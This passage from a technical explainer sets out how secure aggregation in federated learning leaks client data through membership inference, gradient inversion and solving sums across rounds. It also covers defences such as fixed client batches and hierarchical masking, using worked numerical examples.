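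Suppose the attacker knows how the target's update would change if the record were included. This is realistic for a server in FedSGD, which has the model and can compute the record's gradient. Suppose also that the change is a tenth as large as the normal variation between clients, in each of 100,000 independent coordinates. In a sum over 50 clients, the variation of the other 49 hides the change in any one coordinate. But the attacker can combine the evidence from all the coordinates, which puts the two possibilities $0.1 \times \sqrt{100{,}000}/\sqrt{49} = 4.5$ standard deviations apart. The attacker would guess correctly about 99% of the time. In a sum over 1,000 clients, the separation is 1.0 standard deviation and the attacker is right about 69% of the time. Real attacks do worse, because real gradients vary in fewer independent directions and the attacker rarely knows the rest of the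 target's update. *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, by Ngo, Östman and co-authors, is cited in the survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024).

Some membership tests need only the finished result. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes one for institutions that jointly look for patterns in donors' immune cells. The attacker takes the published patterns and measures how much of a donor's data they leave unexplained. This amount tends to be smaller for donors whose data helped produce the patterns, so a small amount suggests membership. Hiding each institution's contribution doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack doesn't use it.

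Experiments with less informed attackers are more reassuring. Lam and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of faces and gave only the target client a large share of images of people of one race. An attacker then tried to detect whether sums of updates included the target's. Its success fell quickly as the number of clients in each sum grew.

Even a successful test on a sum doesn't identify the client who had the record. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes this limit for pharmaceutical companies that train a model together. If all of them take part in every round, a company can learn that one of the others trained on a particular sample but can't tell which. The project combined secure aggregation with legal controls and judged the remaining risk acceptable. In the running example, a positive test on a group sum leaves 50 possible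 sources instead of 1,000, and in a region with three hospitals it leaves three.

The condition about taking part in every round matters because, when participation varies, Kerkouche and colleagues can attribute membership to individual clients. They train a separate membership detector for each round and combine the results. Earlier methods trained one network at the end and needed the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

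### What the other members can see

As in the six-client example, a member who receives its group's model after each group average can subtract its own contribution if it knows the group's example count. In a group of 50, this leaves the sum of the other 49 members' contributions, while a client who receives only the global model can at best isolate a sum over 999 clients. The leading term of Elkordy and colleagues' bound is then $0.0103\,d^*$ for a fellow group member and $0.0005\,d^*$ for a client who receives only global models. Sending group models back therefore lets all 50 members learn about as much about their group as the central server can.

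*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers’ Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests what an attacking client that follows the protocol can do with two consecutive models.

1. It subtracts the old model from the new one and divides by the learning rate.
2. It treats the result as the update of one imaginary client that holds everybody's images.
3. It adjusts a set of random images until training on them would produce the same update.

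The attacker doesn't need to know how many clients there are, but it has to guess the total number of images correctly. The experiments also assume that it has already recovered the labels. It doesn't subtract its own update, although doing so would leave fewer images to find.

Wilson and colleagues ran the attack against 2, 4 and 8 clients, each of which trained for three steps on the same 16 images. They used images from ImageNet and MNIST and attacked after the first round, when the model was almost untrained. The attack recovered recognisable images in all three cases, but quality declined as the number of clients or images per client increased. The raw reconstructions were 32 pixels wide, compared with 128 for the originals. Sharpening them with a pretrained image generator improved a standard measure of visual similarity by 20% to 30%. Another generator produced photorealistic pictures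 that share the target's general shape, but their fine detail comes from the generator, so it is not evidence of what the victim's image contained.

Treating the group as one imaginary client is an approximation, because real clients drift apart during local training. Its expected error grows with $(K-1)/N$, where $K$ is the number of clients and $N$ is the total number of images. With 16 images per client, this ratio is 0.031 for two clients and 0.055 for eight, and it never exceeds 0.0625, so the approximation would be almost as good for a group of 50. The larger obstacle is the number of unknown images, which would rise from 128 for eight clients to 800 for 50 and 16,000 for 1,000. The experiments are therefore strong evidence of a risk in a small consortium of hospitals or a region with a handful of members, but they don't show whether a group of 50 faces the same risk.

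### Several rounds as a system of equations

A sum that hides its members in one round may not hide them when the server compares it with the next one. Return to the three clients with values 5, 8 and 4 from the masking example, and suppose secure aggregation works perfectly. In round 1 all three take part. In round 2, client 3's phone is offline and the other two send the same values as before. The server sees 17 and then 13. In matrix form,

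$$\begin{pmatrix} 17 \\ 13 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 8 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrix of ones and zeros is the participation matrix, $P$, with a row for each round and a column for each client. In general, the server observes $S = PX$, where the rows of $X$ are the clients' updates. Subtracting the lower row from the upper one gives client 3's value, 4, but the server learns only that the values of clients 1 and 2 sum to 13.

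*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) gives this case as an example, along with one that exposes every client. If clients 1 and 2 take part in one round, clients 2 and 3 in the next, and clients 1 and 3 in the one after, the server sees sums of 13, 12 and 9. Client 1's value is $(13 - 12 + 9)/2 = 5$, and the other two follow by subtraction. This works even though no client was alone in a sum and no two sums differed by just one client. In general, the server can isolate a client if some combination of the rows of $P$ has a one in that client's column and zeros everywhere else.

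So and colleagues prove that if the server picks a fixed number of clients at random each round, and the chosen and unchosen clients each make up a substantial fraction of all $N$ clients, then after $N$ rounds the server can solve for every client's model from the sums with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as $N$ grows.

The proof assumes that what each client sends doesn't change between rounds. That is the worst case, and it is most accurate late in training, when the model has nearly stopped changing. If clients 1 and 2 had sent 4.8 and 7.9 in the second round, the server would have received 12.7 and estimated client 3's value as 4.3 instead of 4. Larger changes between rounds make the estimate worse. More rounds can improve it, and they also add new information about the client's data. Elkordy and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and so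 did the leak they measured. In their MNIST test, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy after leaking 0.058% of the information in a client's dataset. FedSGD leaked less in each round but needed more rounds to reach the same accuracy, and leaked 0.11% in total.

Group sums leave the server with only 50 unknown clients per system of equations instead of 1,000, and moving clients between groups creates another weakness. Suppose a client moves from group A to group B between rounds, and nothing else changes. Group A's sum falls by the client's update and group B's rises by the same amount, so the server can compute the update from either change. A server that saw only the total over all 1,000 clients would learn nothing from the move, because the total stays the same. Phones that connect to the nearest base station would change groups like this all the time.

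### When the server doesn't know who took part

If the intermediaries choose the participants, the server may not know $P$. Lam and colleagues recover it from the sums themselves. Each column of $P$ is a list of zeros and ones that records when one client took part, and it must be a combination of the columns of $S$. Many such lists might fit, so the attack also uses participation counts from device statistics, for example that a phone took part three times in rounds 1 to 5 and twice in rounds 6 to 10. For each client in turn, a solver searches for a list that fits both the sums and the counts. Once the server has $P$, it finds the updates by least squares.

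The simulations used artificial updates that stayed the same from round to round. In each round 10% of clients took part, and the server had a count for every ten rounds. Recovery was complete for 128 clients after 256 rounds, for 512 clients after 1,024 rounds and for 1,024 clients after 2,048 rounds. It failed completely when there were no more rounds than clients. If the pattern holds for smaller groups, recovery from the sum of a group of 50 would take about 100 rounds, compared with about 2,000 for the sum over all 1,000 clients.

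Less detailed statistics delay the attack more than they prevent it. With 256 clients and 512 rounds, the solver recovered all the columns from counts over 10 rounds, 94% from counts over 20 and 2% from counts over 80. With 1,024 rounds, it recovered 44% from counts over 80 rounds.

The results on real training depend on whether the server follows the protocol. Lam and colleagues simulated 100 clients training a small image network on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. In their main experiments, the server broke the protocol by repeatedly sending out the same model, so the clients' updates hardly changed, and the attack recovered $P$ exactly in nearly all settings. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that such a server can go further, for example by sending different models to different clients.

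When the server updated the model normally, the attack worked only if the updates were small. For clients with 64 images, batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001, it recovered all of $P$ when clients made up to four passes over their data per round. It recovered 35% with eight passes and nothing with 16 passes. With a learning rate ten times higher, it usually failed. An honest-but-curious server can therefore disaggregate sums under some ordinary training settings, but the attack fails under many others because the clients' updates change too much.

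If disaggregation succeeds, the attacker can reconstruct images from a single client's gradient instead of a sum. Lam and colleagues measured the quality of reconstructed CIFAR-100 images in decibels, where each drop of 10 means ten times the squared error. With one image per client, the quality was 36.5 for a single client's gradient, 18.8 for the sum of two, 13.9 for four and 6.1 for 32. Disaggregation brings the quality back to 36.5. For the noisier updates of federated averaging, the quality was 18.6 after disaggregation in an attack on 100 clients, compared with 13.3 for a sum of ten clients without disaggregation.

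### Overlapping sums within one round

The three-pair example needed three rounds because the server saw one sum at a time. If three colluding parties each had one of those sums, they could solve the same equations in a single round. Clients see different sums in decentralised federated learning, which has no server, because each client averages its model with those of a different set of neighbours in a network.

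Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Topology Betrays Privacy*, attack such systems even when secure aggregation also hides each neighbour's weight in the average. The colluding clients follow the protocol and share only what they see. They subtract their own contributions, which leaves several weighted sums of the honest clients' models. They know neither the weights nor the models, but after scaling, the weights are small whole numbers. One honest client's weights across all the observed sums form a vector that is unusually short compared with other whole-number vectors that fit the observations. Lattice reduction, a family of algorithms from cryptography for finding short vectors, can find such candidates. The attackers discard those that contradict what they know about the network, then solve for the models.

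The attack needs many colluders. In simulated networks with 10 clients and 20 links, where 60% of the clients colluded, the candidate solutions included all the correct weights in 98% of trials, but there were about 1,500 candidates on average. With 80% colluding, the correct weights were always among the candidates, which numbered about 18. With 20 clients, 40 links and 70% colluding, the success rate was 72%. Some wrong candidates still produced recognisable images. The attackers can get exact updates only in the first round, when every client starts from the same known model. In later rounds they recover a client's model but don't know what it was before local training.

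Very little of this carries over to 20 separate groups of 50. The attack needs at least as many different sums as there are hidden clients, and those sums must overlap. Here each client belongs to one group, so sums from two groups have no unknowns in common. All members of a group receive the same average, so 40 colluders who share what they received still have only one equation. They can subtract their own updates to get the sum of the other ten, but lattice reduction reveals nothing more. The risk returns if designers let groups overlap, for example if a phone reports the same update to two base stations that each forward a sum.

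Changes in participation between rounds don't supply the missing variety, because the lattice method requires the hidden values to be the same in every equation, up to tiny errors. Yu and colleagues' error-tolerant version matched the results of exact arithmetic on all three of their datasets when numbers were kept to eight decimal places, but often failed with four. Training changes an update by far more than these rounding errors between rounds, so Lam and colleagues' attack, which tolerates larger changes, is the more relevant threat. Noise added to the sums also kept the lattice attack from recovering everything.

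### Keeping the same clients together

The server can't use the equations to separate two clients who always take part together, because their columns in $P$ are identical. A defence by So and colleagues uses this fact by dividing the clients into batches of $T$ clients and requiring the server to select all of a batch or none of it. Any sum the server can work out, over any number of rounds, then covers at least $T$ clients.

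If eight clients are grouped into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}, a server that wants four clients per round chooses two of the pairs, giving six possible selections. The server may learn the sum of clients 1 and 2 but can never separate their updates, even with methods more elaborate than adding and subtracting. So and colleagues prove that any selection rule with this guarantee must also group clients into inseparable batches.

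The drawback is slower training when clients are offline, because one missing member rules out the whole batch. So and colleagues studied 120 clients with 12 chosen per round. Suppose each client is unavailable 30% of the time. If the 12 must always be one fixed group, a given group is complete with probability $0.7^{12}$, or 1.4%, and at least one of the ten groups is complete in only 13% of rounds. The server skips the other 87%. With batches of three, a batch is complete 34% of the time, and the server almost always finds the four complete batches it needs among the 40.

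Their experiments on CIFAR-10 followed this pattern, with each client unavailable between 10% and 50% of the time. Fixed groups of 12 gave the best privacy, the fewest participants and the lowest accuracy. Batches of three, four or six were nearly as accurate as random selection when clients had similar data, and more accurate when each client had mostly one class of image and clients with certain classes dropped out more often. Batches of three and four also had almost the same number of participants per round as random selection.

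For a sum over a batch of three clients, the leading term of the mutual-information bound is $0.20\,d^*$, 20 times its value for a full group of 50. The guarantee prevents the server from isolating a client, but the remaining sums may be small enough for attacks like those Wilson and colleagues ran against two and four clients.

In the running example, an intermediary could follow the strictest version of the rule and report only when all 50 members are present. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, that happens with probability $0.9^{50}$, or about once in 194 rounds. With ten fixed batches of five, each batch is complete 59% of the time, so about 30 members take part in a typical round, compared with 45 if the intermediary accepted everybody available. The server could then narrow a member's update down to a sum of five, but no further. If a phone drops out in the middle of a round, the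 intermediary would also have to leave out the other four updates in its batch. Fixed grouping therefore loses far fewer updates when the members are companies or hospitals with reliable servers, which can all take part in every round, than when they are phones.

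## Secure aggregation inside each group

The clients of a group can hide their updates from the intermediary by running the pairwise-masking protocol among themselves. The intermediary acts as the server does in the flat protocol and obtains the group sum but no individual update.

In the six-client example, intermediary A would learn only that its group's weighted total is 800 over 400 examples. The central server would still receive the averages 2 and 5, so it could infer as much about each member as it could without masks. But the intermediary could no longer run gradient inversion on single updates or pass them to the server, and colluding with the server would not expose them unless enough clients also colluded. In a group of 50 with a secret-sharing threshold of 26, any 26 members hold enough shares to rebuild another member's masks, whereas isolating that client by subtraction would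 take all 49 other members.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues recommend masking within each group because their intermediary may be an ordinary client that the others have elected. An elected client keeps the role for as long as it is online, so a curious one could collect its neighbours' updates over many rounds if masking did not limit it to seeing sums.

### Google's 2019 production system

In Google's production system, each Aggregator process in the company's data centres ran secure aggregation separately over its own phones. The Master Aggregator then added the resulting sums without any masking. This allowed larger rounds than a single run of the protocol could handle. Several of the protocol's resource requirements grow with the square of the number of clients, which in practice limited one run to hundreds of phones, as Bonawitz and colleagues reported in 2019.

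1. Prepare: the phones set up their shared secrets. A phone that drops out here does not count towards the sum.
2. Commit: each remaining phone uploads its masked update, and the Aggregator adds it to a running total.
3. Finalization: the phones still connected send the shares that let the Aggregator remove the leftover masks.

Each training task had a minimum group size, $k$, so every update went into a sum over at least $k$ phones. With $k = 50$, the running example's 1,000 phones could form at most 20 groups, and the Master Aggregator would receive each group's sum.

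Google ran both layers, so the protection came from the masks and from $k$. The masks hid individual updates even from someone who could read an Aggregator's memory, and $k$ set the minimum group size.

Users had to trust Google to apply the masks. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that device owners could, with substantial effort, check this by inspecting the software on their phones, but could not verify what ran on the servers.

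### Fewer pairs, smaller crowds

A protocol over $n$ clients has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair has to agree on a mask. A single protocol over 1,000 clients has 499,500 pairs. Splitting those clients into 20 groups of 50 reduces this to 1,225 pairs per group, or 24,500 in total.

| | One protocol over 1,000 clients | 20 protocols over 50 clients each |
|---|---|---|
| Mask partners per client | 999 | 49 |
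| Client pairs | 499,500 | 24,500 |
| Masks to regenerate if 10% drop out after masking | 90,900 | 5,400 |
| Data sent per client, relative to no protection | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| Clients in each visible sum, with no dropouts | 1,000 | 50 |
| Leading term of the leakage bound per round | $0.0005\,d^*$ | $0.0101\,d^*$ |

The largest reduction is in the server's computation after clients drop out. If 100 of the 1,000 clients drop out after the masks are in place, then without groups the server has to regenerate the mask that each of them shared with each of the 900 survivors, plus the survivors' 900 private masks. Each mask has one number per model parameter, so a model with a million parameters requires about 91 billion pseudorandom numbers. With 20 groups of 50 and five dropouts in each, the intermediaries together generate 5.4 billion, and they can work in parallel.

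Clients save much less bandwidth, because each one expands its masks from short secrets and uploads a single masked vector. The table's figures for data sent use the cost formula from the 2016 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, for about a million 16-bit parameters. For a group of 50, most of the remaining overhead comes from using 22 bits per number instead of 16 so that the sum doesn't overflow.

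Chandrasekaran and colleagues advise keeping groups small so that secure aggregation stays fast. But this weakens privacy about as much as it speeds up aggregation. With groups of 50, each client has 20 times fewer mask partners than in the flat protocol, and the leading term of Elkordy and colleagues' leakage bound is 20 times higher.

A sparser pattern of masks avoids much of this trade-off. In SecAgg+, a successor to the 2016 protocol, each client shares masks with only some of the others, and the number of partners grows with the logarithm of the number of clients. If each of the 1,000 clients had 49 partners chosen at random from the whole population, there would be 24,500 pairs, the same number as with separate groups of 50. But the masks would almost certainly link all the clients, so they would cancel only in the total. With separate groups, the masks cancel within each group, which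 exposes 20 sums instead of one.

With a sparse pattern, an attacker who controls enough of one client's partners can unmask that client. Random selection makes this unlikely but not impossible. *SwiftAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the guarantee as probabilistic, whereas the original protocol's guarantee holds in the worst case.

Google adopted a more efficient protocol of this kind. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that it handled thousands of clients per round and models with millions of parameters, and that Google used it to train keyboard language models and Android's text selection. By then there was much less need to split a round into groups, which had been done because of the limit of a few hundred phones.

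### Measured running times

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that secure aggregation took 2 to 30 seconds per round, with larger models taking longer. They tested small image classifiers, using the module that comes with TensorFlow Federated, Google's research library. Secure aggregation would add 7 to 100 minutes to their 200-round training runs. They did not time a complete three-layer system, with elections and a separate protocol in every group.

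*One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) reports measurements for 50 simulated clients, as many as in each group of the running example. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, each client took 0.43 seconds on average to generate keys, encrypt and mask a vector of 8,192 numbers, and the server took 0.19 seconds. But each client uploaded 787 kilobytes, about 12 times as much as without protection. If upload size grows in proportion to the vector, each client would have to upload nearly 100 megabytes per round for a model with a million parameters, so the protocol suits small models on small devices.

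*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) compares the data sent per round in a three-layer system by six groups of five clients that train on motion-sensor readings from smartphones. Its protocol, TierSecAgg, needs 4.19 megabytes, compared with 4.47 for a standard secure-aggregation protocol and about 286 for homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers while they stay encrypted. TierSecAgg also hides each group's result from the central server, which plain secure aggregation in each group does not. The 4.19 megabytes exclude the preparation each group does before a round, which adds significant communication.

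### When clients drop out

Suppose a group starts with 50 phones. Two drop out while the group sets up its secrets, two more before they upload, and five after uploading. The group sum covers all 46 uploaded updates, including those from the last five phones to leave, because the 41 remaining phones hold shares of those five phones' private masks. If too few phones remain to meet the threshold, they do not send their shares, and the intermediary cannot recover any sum. The group's updates then can't be used in that round, but they stay private.

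A sum can therefore cover fewer clients than the minimum group size $k$. A group that starts with 50 clients and has a threshold of 34 can produce a sum over only 34. If ten of those collude with the intermediary, only 24 clients are left to hide one another's updates. An operator who wants each update hidden among a certain number of clients has to set the threshold high enough to guarantee it, but a higher threshold makes the aggregation more likely to fail.

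Small groups also fail more often than large ones, because the share of clients that drop out varies more. Google's phones had a dropout rate between 6% and 10%. Suppose each client has a 10% chance of dropping out, independently, and the protocol needs four fifths of the clients, the strictest of Bonawitz and colleagues' thresholds. A group of 50 then fails if more than ten clients drop out, which happens about 0.9% of the time, so at least one of 20 groups fails in 17% of rounds. A flat protocol over 1,000 clients fails only if more than 200 drop out, which almost never happens. With a threshold of two thirds, the failure rate for a group of 50 falls to about four in a million.

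When secure aggregation runs separately inside each group, a failure loses only that group's updates instead of the whole round. Similarly, a crashed Aggregator in Google's design took only its own phones out of the round. Losing a group can still bias the model if clients are grouped by region, because the round then contains no data from that region.

Google reduced the risk by inviting more phones than it needed, typically 130% of the target, or 65 for a group of 50. When few phones were eligible, the server told those it turned away when to reconnect, so that enough would be online together. If too few arrived before a deadline, the server abandoned the round. A consortium with three hospitals in a region cannot recruit more members, so it has to merge that region with another or accept a sum over three hospitals.

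When each group unmasks its own sum, each group must meet the threshold. Designs that keep the masks on until all groups have reported can apply one condition to the whole system. *On the Fundamental Limits of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation* (2026) proves that secure aggregation with failing clients and intermediaries is possible if and only if the total number of surviving clients across all surviving intermediaries exceeds the collusion threshold $T$. If three of the 20 intermediaries fail, each serving 50 clients, and 10% of the remaining clients drop out, 765 clients survive, so the condition holds for any $T$ up to 764.

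### Passing partial results between groups

Clients can also do this without intermediaries, by passing masked partial results from one group to the next. In SwiftAgg, a protocol by Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, only the last group sends anything to the server. To tolerate $T$ colluding clients and $D$ dropouts, each group needs $T + D + 1$ members. For example, with $T = 1$ and $D = 1$, each group has three members, so six clients form two groups. Suppose the clients in the first group hold the values 5, 8 and 4 and those in the second hold 6, 2 and 7, with all arithmetic modulo 101.

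1. Each client picks a random number and computes its value plus 1, 2 and 3 times that number. These are its shares for positions 1, 2 and 3 in its group. The client with value 5 picks 20, so its shares are 25, 45 and 65. A single share reveals nothing about the value.
2. Each member adds up the three shares it holds, including its own.
3. Each member of the first group sends its result to the member in the same position in the second group, who adds it to their own.
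4. The members of the second group send their totals to the server.

| Position | Group 1 result | Group 2 result | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 73 | 23 |
| 2 | 85 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 88 | 5 |

The numbers sent to the server lie on a straight line that falls by 9 at each position, so the line's value at position 0 is 23 + 9 = 32, the sum of all six values. The server never sees the group sums of 17 and 15. Any two points determine the line, so if the last member goes offline after handing out its shares, the server can still work out 32 from 23 and 14. For larger $T$, clients use curves instead of lines, and the server needs $T + 1$ points.

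SwiftAgg greatly reduces what the server receives, but clients send much more to one another. With 1,000 clients in groups of 50, $T = 29$ and $D = 20$, the server needs only 30 messages the size of the model. Clients exchange up to 999 × 50 = 49,950 such messages, or about 50 each, compared with 1.38 per client for masking within a group. The protocol assumes private links between clients, which phones usually lack. If the server had to relay these messages, it would lose its bandwidth savings.

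Dropouts are an even bigger problem. A client that receives nothing from the previous group sends nothing, so one missing client breaks the chain for its position in every later group. With 20 groups and a 10% dropout rate, a chain survives with probability $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, which leaves about six of the 50 chains. The server would usually not get the 30 messages it needs. This does not contradict SwiftAgg's guarantee, which covers up to $D = 20$ dropouts across the whole system, far fewer than the 100 in this example. The protocol therefore suits a modest number of reliable institutions better than a large number of phones.

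In *CodedPaddedFL and CodedSecAgg*, Schlegel, Kumar and colleagues (2021) observe that if each group ran their secure aggregation scheme separately, the server would learn every group's summed gradient. To prevent this, the groups combine their shares in a tree, and only one, the master group, reports to the server. With eight groups, groups 2, 4, 6 and 8 first pass their shares to groups 1, 3, 5 and 7. Groups 3 and 7 then pass the combined shares to groups 1 and 5, and group 5 passes its result to group 1, the master group. Twenty groups would need five steps, compared with 19 in SwiftAgg's chain. The tree is faster than the chain but no more robust to dropouts, because each share the master group sends still depends on one client from every group.

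CodedSecAgg trains only linear regression models, though clients can first transform their data so that such a model captures nonlinear patterns. Before training, clients exchange secret shares of a matrix computed from their data. With the experiments' 2,000 features and ten digit classes, each member of a group of 50 would upload about 99 million numbers to train a model with 20,000 parameters. In simulations with 120 devices, CodedSecAgg reached 95% accuracy on MNIST 6.6 to 18.7 times faster than LightSecAgg, another secure aggregation protocol. The advantage was smallest when the scheme had to protect against 60 colluding parties.

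Other designs split each update among several aggregators instead of dividing the clients into groups. In *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client adds noise to its gradient and sends one random-looking share to each of several intermediate servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the central server combines these totals into the noisy sum of all the clients' gradients. With three intermediate servers, 1,000 clients would send 3,000 shares and need no pairwise masks. No single server can read an update, but all three together can, so their operators have to be independent.

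In *DisAgg* (2026), a small committee of clients plays the same role. The server's computation no longer grows with the number of clients, but each committee member's work is proportional to the number of clients times the model size.

### From masks to trusted hardware at Google

Some of Google's own difficulties came from coordinating phones, which had to wait for one another while a round formed and again while the server aggregated. Each wait needed a time limit and a minimum number of participants. Daly and colleagues reported in a 2024 review that small changes in these settings could cause abrupt failures that were hard to debug. Waiting phones were also more likely to drop out. Daly and colleagues also identified a security gap, since a malicious provider could inject fake clients to isolate one person's update.

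*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) proposed using trusted execution environments instead. These are protected areas of a processor that keep a program's data hidden from the machine's operator and let outsiders check which program is running. Meta's Papaya system already used them to aggregate updates computed on phones. The Google system that Daly, Xiao and colleagues describe in 2026 moves the training itself off the phones.

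1. The phone checks that a public log lists both the software of a key-management service and the programs allowed to process its data.
2. It encrypts its training examples and uploads them once.
3. The key-management service, which also runs in protected hardware, gives the decryption keys only to the listed programs.
4. Those programs train the model in protected hardware and release only results with differentially private noise.

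Google has trained keyboard models this way. With the old system, a Japanese language model took 38 days to train. Of the 35.5 million available phones, only 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. An English model took three weeks to train instead of two months and used about a third of the previous production model's privacy budget. Typing speed and the rate at which users changed the keyboard's suggestions stayed about the same.

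In the new system, the operator sees neither masked updates nor group sums, so users no longer depend on a minimum group size. But their data now leave the phone in encrypted form, and the secrecy of the data depends on the processors. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current versions of such hardware have known security limitations. The operator can still see which uploads each training round uses, but not their contents.

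## Masks that cancel only at the central server

When each group runs its own secure aggregation, the masks cancel as soon as the group's sum is complete, so the central server still sees 20 group sums. If the masks instead cancel only when the server adds all 20 sums, the server learns the total over 1,000 clients and the intermediary learns nothing, because it only adds up masked numbers and passes on the result.

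Information theorists call this arrangement hierarchical secure aggregation. Each client sends one message to its relay, and each relay sends one message to the server. SwiftAgg and CodedSecAgg also hide group sums from the server, but their clients must send partial results to one another. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Communication and Key Rate Region for Hierarchical Secure Aggregation*, worked out the least communication and randomness that hierarchical secure aggregation needs when some clients collude with a relay or with the server.

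### Two conditions

There are $U$ relays with $V$ clients each. Client $v$ at relay $u$ has an update $W_{u,v}$, rounded to whole numbers as in the pairwise-mask protocol, and a secret key $Z_{u,v}$ that it uses as a mask. The client sends a message $X_{u,v}$ to its relay, and relay $u$ sends a message $Y_u$ to the server. A set $\mathcal T$ of up to $T$ clients may hand their updates and keys to a relay or to the server.

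Relay security means that the messages a relay receives tell it nothing about the updates, even if it has the help of the colluding clients. Server security means that the server learns nothing beyond the total and what its colluding clients tell it. Let $W$ stand for all the updates and $C_{\mathcal T}$ for the colluders' updates and keys. In terms of mutual information, the two conditions are

$$I\big(X_{u,1},\dots,X_{u,V};\; W \,\big|\, C_{\mathcal T}\big) = 0 \quad \text{for every relay } u,$$

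$$I\Big(Y_1,\dots,Y_U;\; W \,\Big|\, \sum_{u,v} W_{u,v},\; C_{\mathcal T}\Big) = 0 .$$

The quantities after the bar are what the attacker already knows. Given that knowledge, the messages are statistically independent of the updates, so no amount of computing power helps the attacker. Both conditions must hold for every set of $T$ or fewer colluding clients. The relays and the server may each have different colluders, but they do not share what they see with one another.

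Relay security forbids a relay from learning even the total. In practice, a relay that passes the new model down to its clients can work out the total from it, as any client can. Combining the total with the relay's messages reveals nothing more, because those messages are independent of all the updates.

### Six keys from four random numbers

The smallest example in Zhang and colleagues' paper has two relays with three clients each, and one client may collude. A trusted party, the key dealer, draws four independent random numbers, $N_1$ to $N_4$, and combines them into six keys. The paper does the arithmetic modulo 3, but the same keys work modulo 101, which is large enough for the values from the SwiftAgg example. Those are 5, 8 and 4 at relay 1, and 6, 2 and 7 at relay 2. Suppose the dealer draws 40, 75, 12 and 60.

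| Client | Relay | Key | Key (mod 101) | Value | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $N_1$ | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| 2 | 1 | $N_2$ | 75 | 8 | 83 |
| 3 | 1 | $N_3$ | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | $N_4 - N_1$ | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| 5 | 2 | $N_4 - N_2$ | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| 6 | 2 | $-N_3 - 2N_4$ | 70 | 7 | 77 |

Relay 1 adds its three numbers and sends 144, which is 43 modulo 101. Relay 2 sends 191, which is 90. The server adds 43 and 90 and gets 133, or 32, the sum of all six values. In symbols, the two relays send

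$$Y_1 = 17 + (N_1 + N_2 + N_3), \qquad Y_2 = 15 - (N_1 + N_2 + N_3).$$

$N_4$ disappears inside relay 2's sum, and the rest disappears when the server adds the two messages.

Relay 1 receives 45, 83 and 16, each hidden by its own random number. If client 4 colludes with the relay and reveals its key, 20, the relay learns that $N_4 - N_1 = 20$. But $N_4$ could be anything, so $N_1$ could be too. Counting symbols gives the same answer. The four random numbers together carry four symbols of information, and client 4's key accounts for one, so the masks at relay 1 still carry three. The three messages carry at most three symbols, so they reveal nothing about the values. The same holds for relay 2 if a client of relay 1 colludes with it.

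The server sees 43 and 90. Once it knows the total, 32, it can work out the second number from the first, so it could learn more only from the 43. That number is 17 plus $N_1 + N_2 + N_3$, which remains completely random even to someone who knows any one of the six keys. If each group had run its own secure aggregation, the server would have learned the group sums, 17 and 15.

Keys 1, 2, 4 and 5 are not independent, because keys 1 and 4 add up to $N_4$ and so do keys 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues write that any four of the six keys are independent, but their proof needs this only for one relay's three keys and one key from outside, and those are independent. The dependence matters when two clients collude with a relay. If clients 4 and 5 both help relay 1, the difference between their keys is 86 − 20 = 66, which equals $N_1 - N_2$. The relay computes 45 − 83 − 66 = −104, or −3 modulo 101,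 and learns that client 1's value is 3 less than client 2's. Protection against two colluders needs a fifth random number.

### How much randomness the scheme needs

In the theorem, a symbol is one number in the modular arithmetic, such as one masked parameter. Zhang and colleagues prove that a scheme with both kinds of security exists only if

$$T < (U-1)V .$$

When it does, every client must send at least one symbol per symbol of its update, every relay must do the same, and every client must hold at least one symbol of key. All the keys together must contain at least

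$$\max\{\,V+T,\; \min\{UV-1,\; U+T-1\}\,\}$$

independent random symbols. The scheme they construct meets all these minimums at once.

The limit on $T$ comes from relay security. A relay that colludes with every client outside its own group can reproduce all the other relays' messages. It can therefore compute the total as the server does, subtract its colluders' updates and get the sum of its own group's updates. The same reasoning rules out a system with only one relay. The limit partly reflects how strict the definition is, because anyone who sees the new model could do the same subtraction. Egger and colleagues' definition, which treats the total as known to everybody, does not have this limit.

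The term $V+T$ comes from the need to protect clients from their relay. The relay sees $V$ masked messages, which need $V$ independent masks, and these masks must also be independent of the keys of $T$ colluding clients.

The term $U+T-1$ comes from protecting clients against the server. The server receives $U$ relay sums and may learn only their total, so the other $U-1$ independent combinations of those sums must be hidden, and the colluders again add $T$. Since all the keys add up to zero, at most $UV-1$ of them can be independent, which caps this requirement at $UV-1$.

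In the six-client example, hiding updates from the relays takes 3 + 1 = 4 symbols and hiding them from the server takes 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so four are enough. In the running example, with 20 relays of 50 clients each and 100 colluders, the corresponding numbers are 150 and 119, so 150 are enough. A flat scheme needs 999, because its server sees all 1,000 masked updates separately and may learn only their sum, which leaves 999 independent quantities to hide.

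| Colluding clients $T$ | Needed against a relay | Needed against the server | Random symbols per update symbol |
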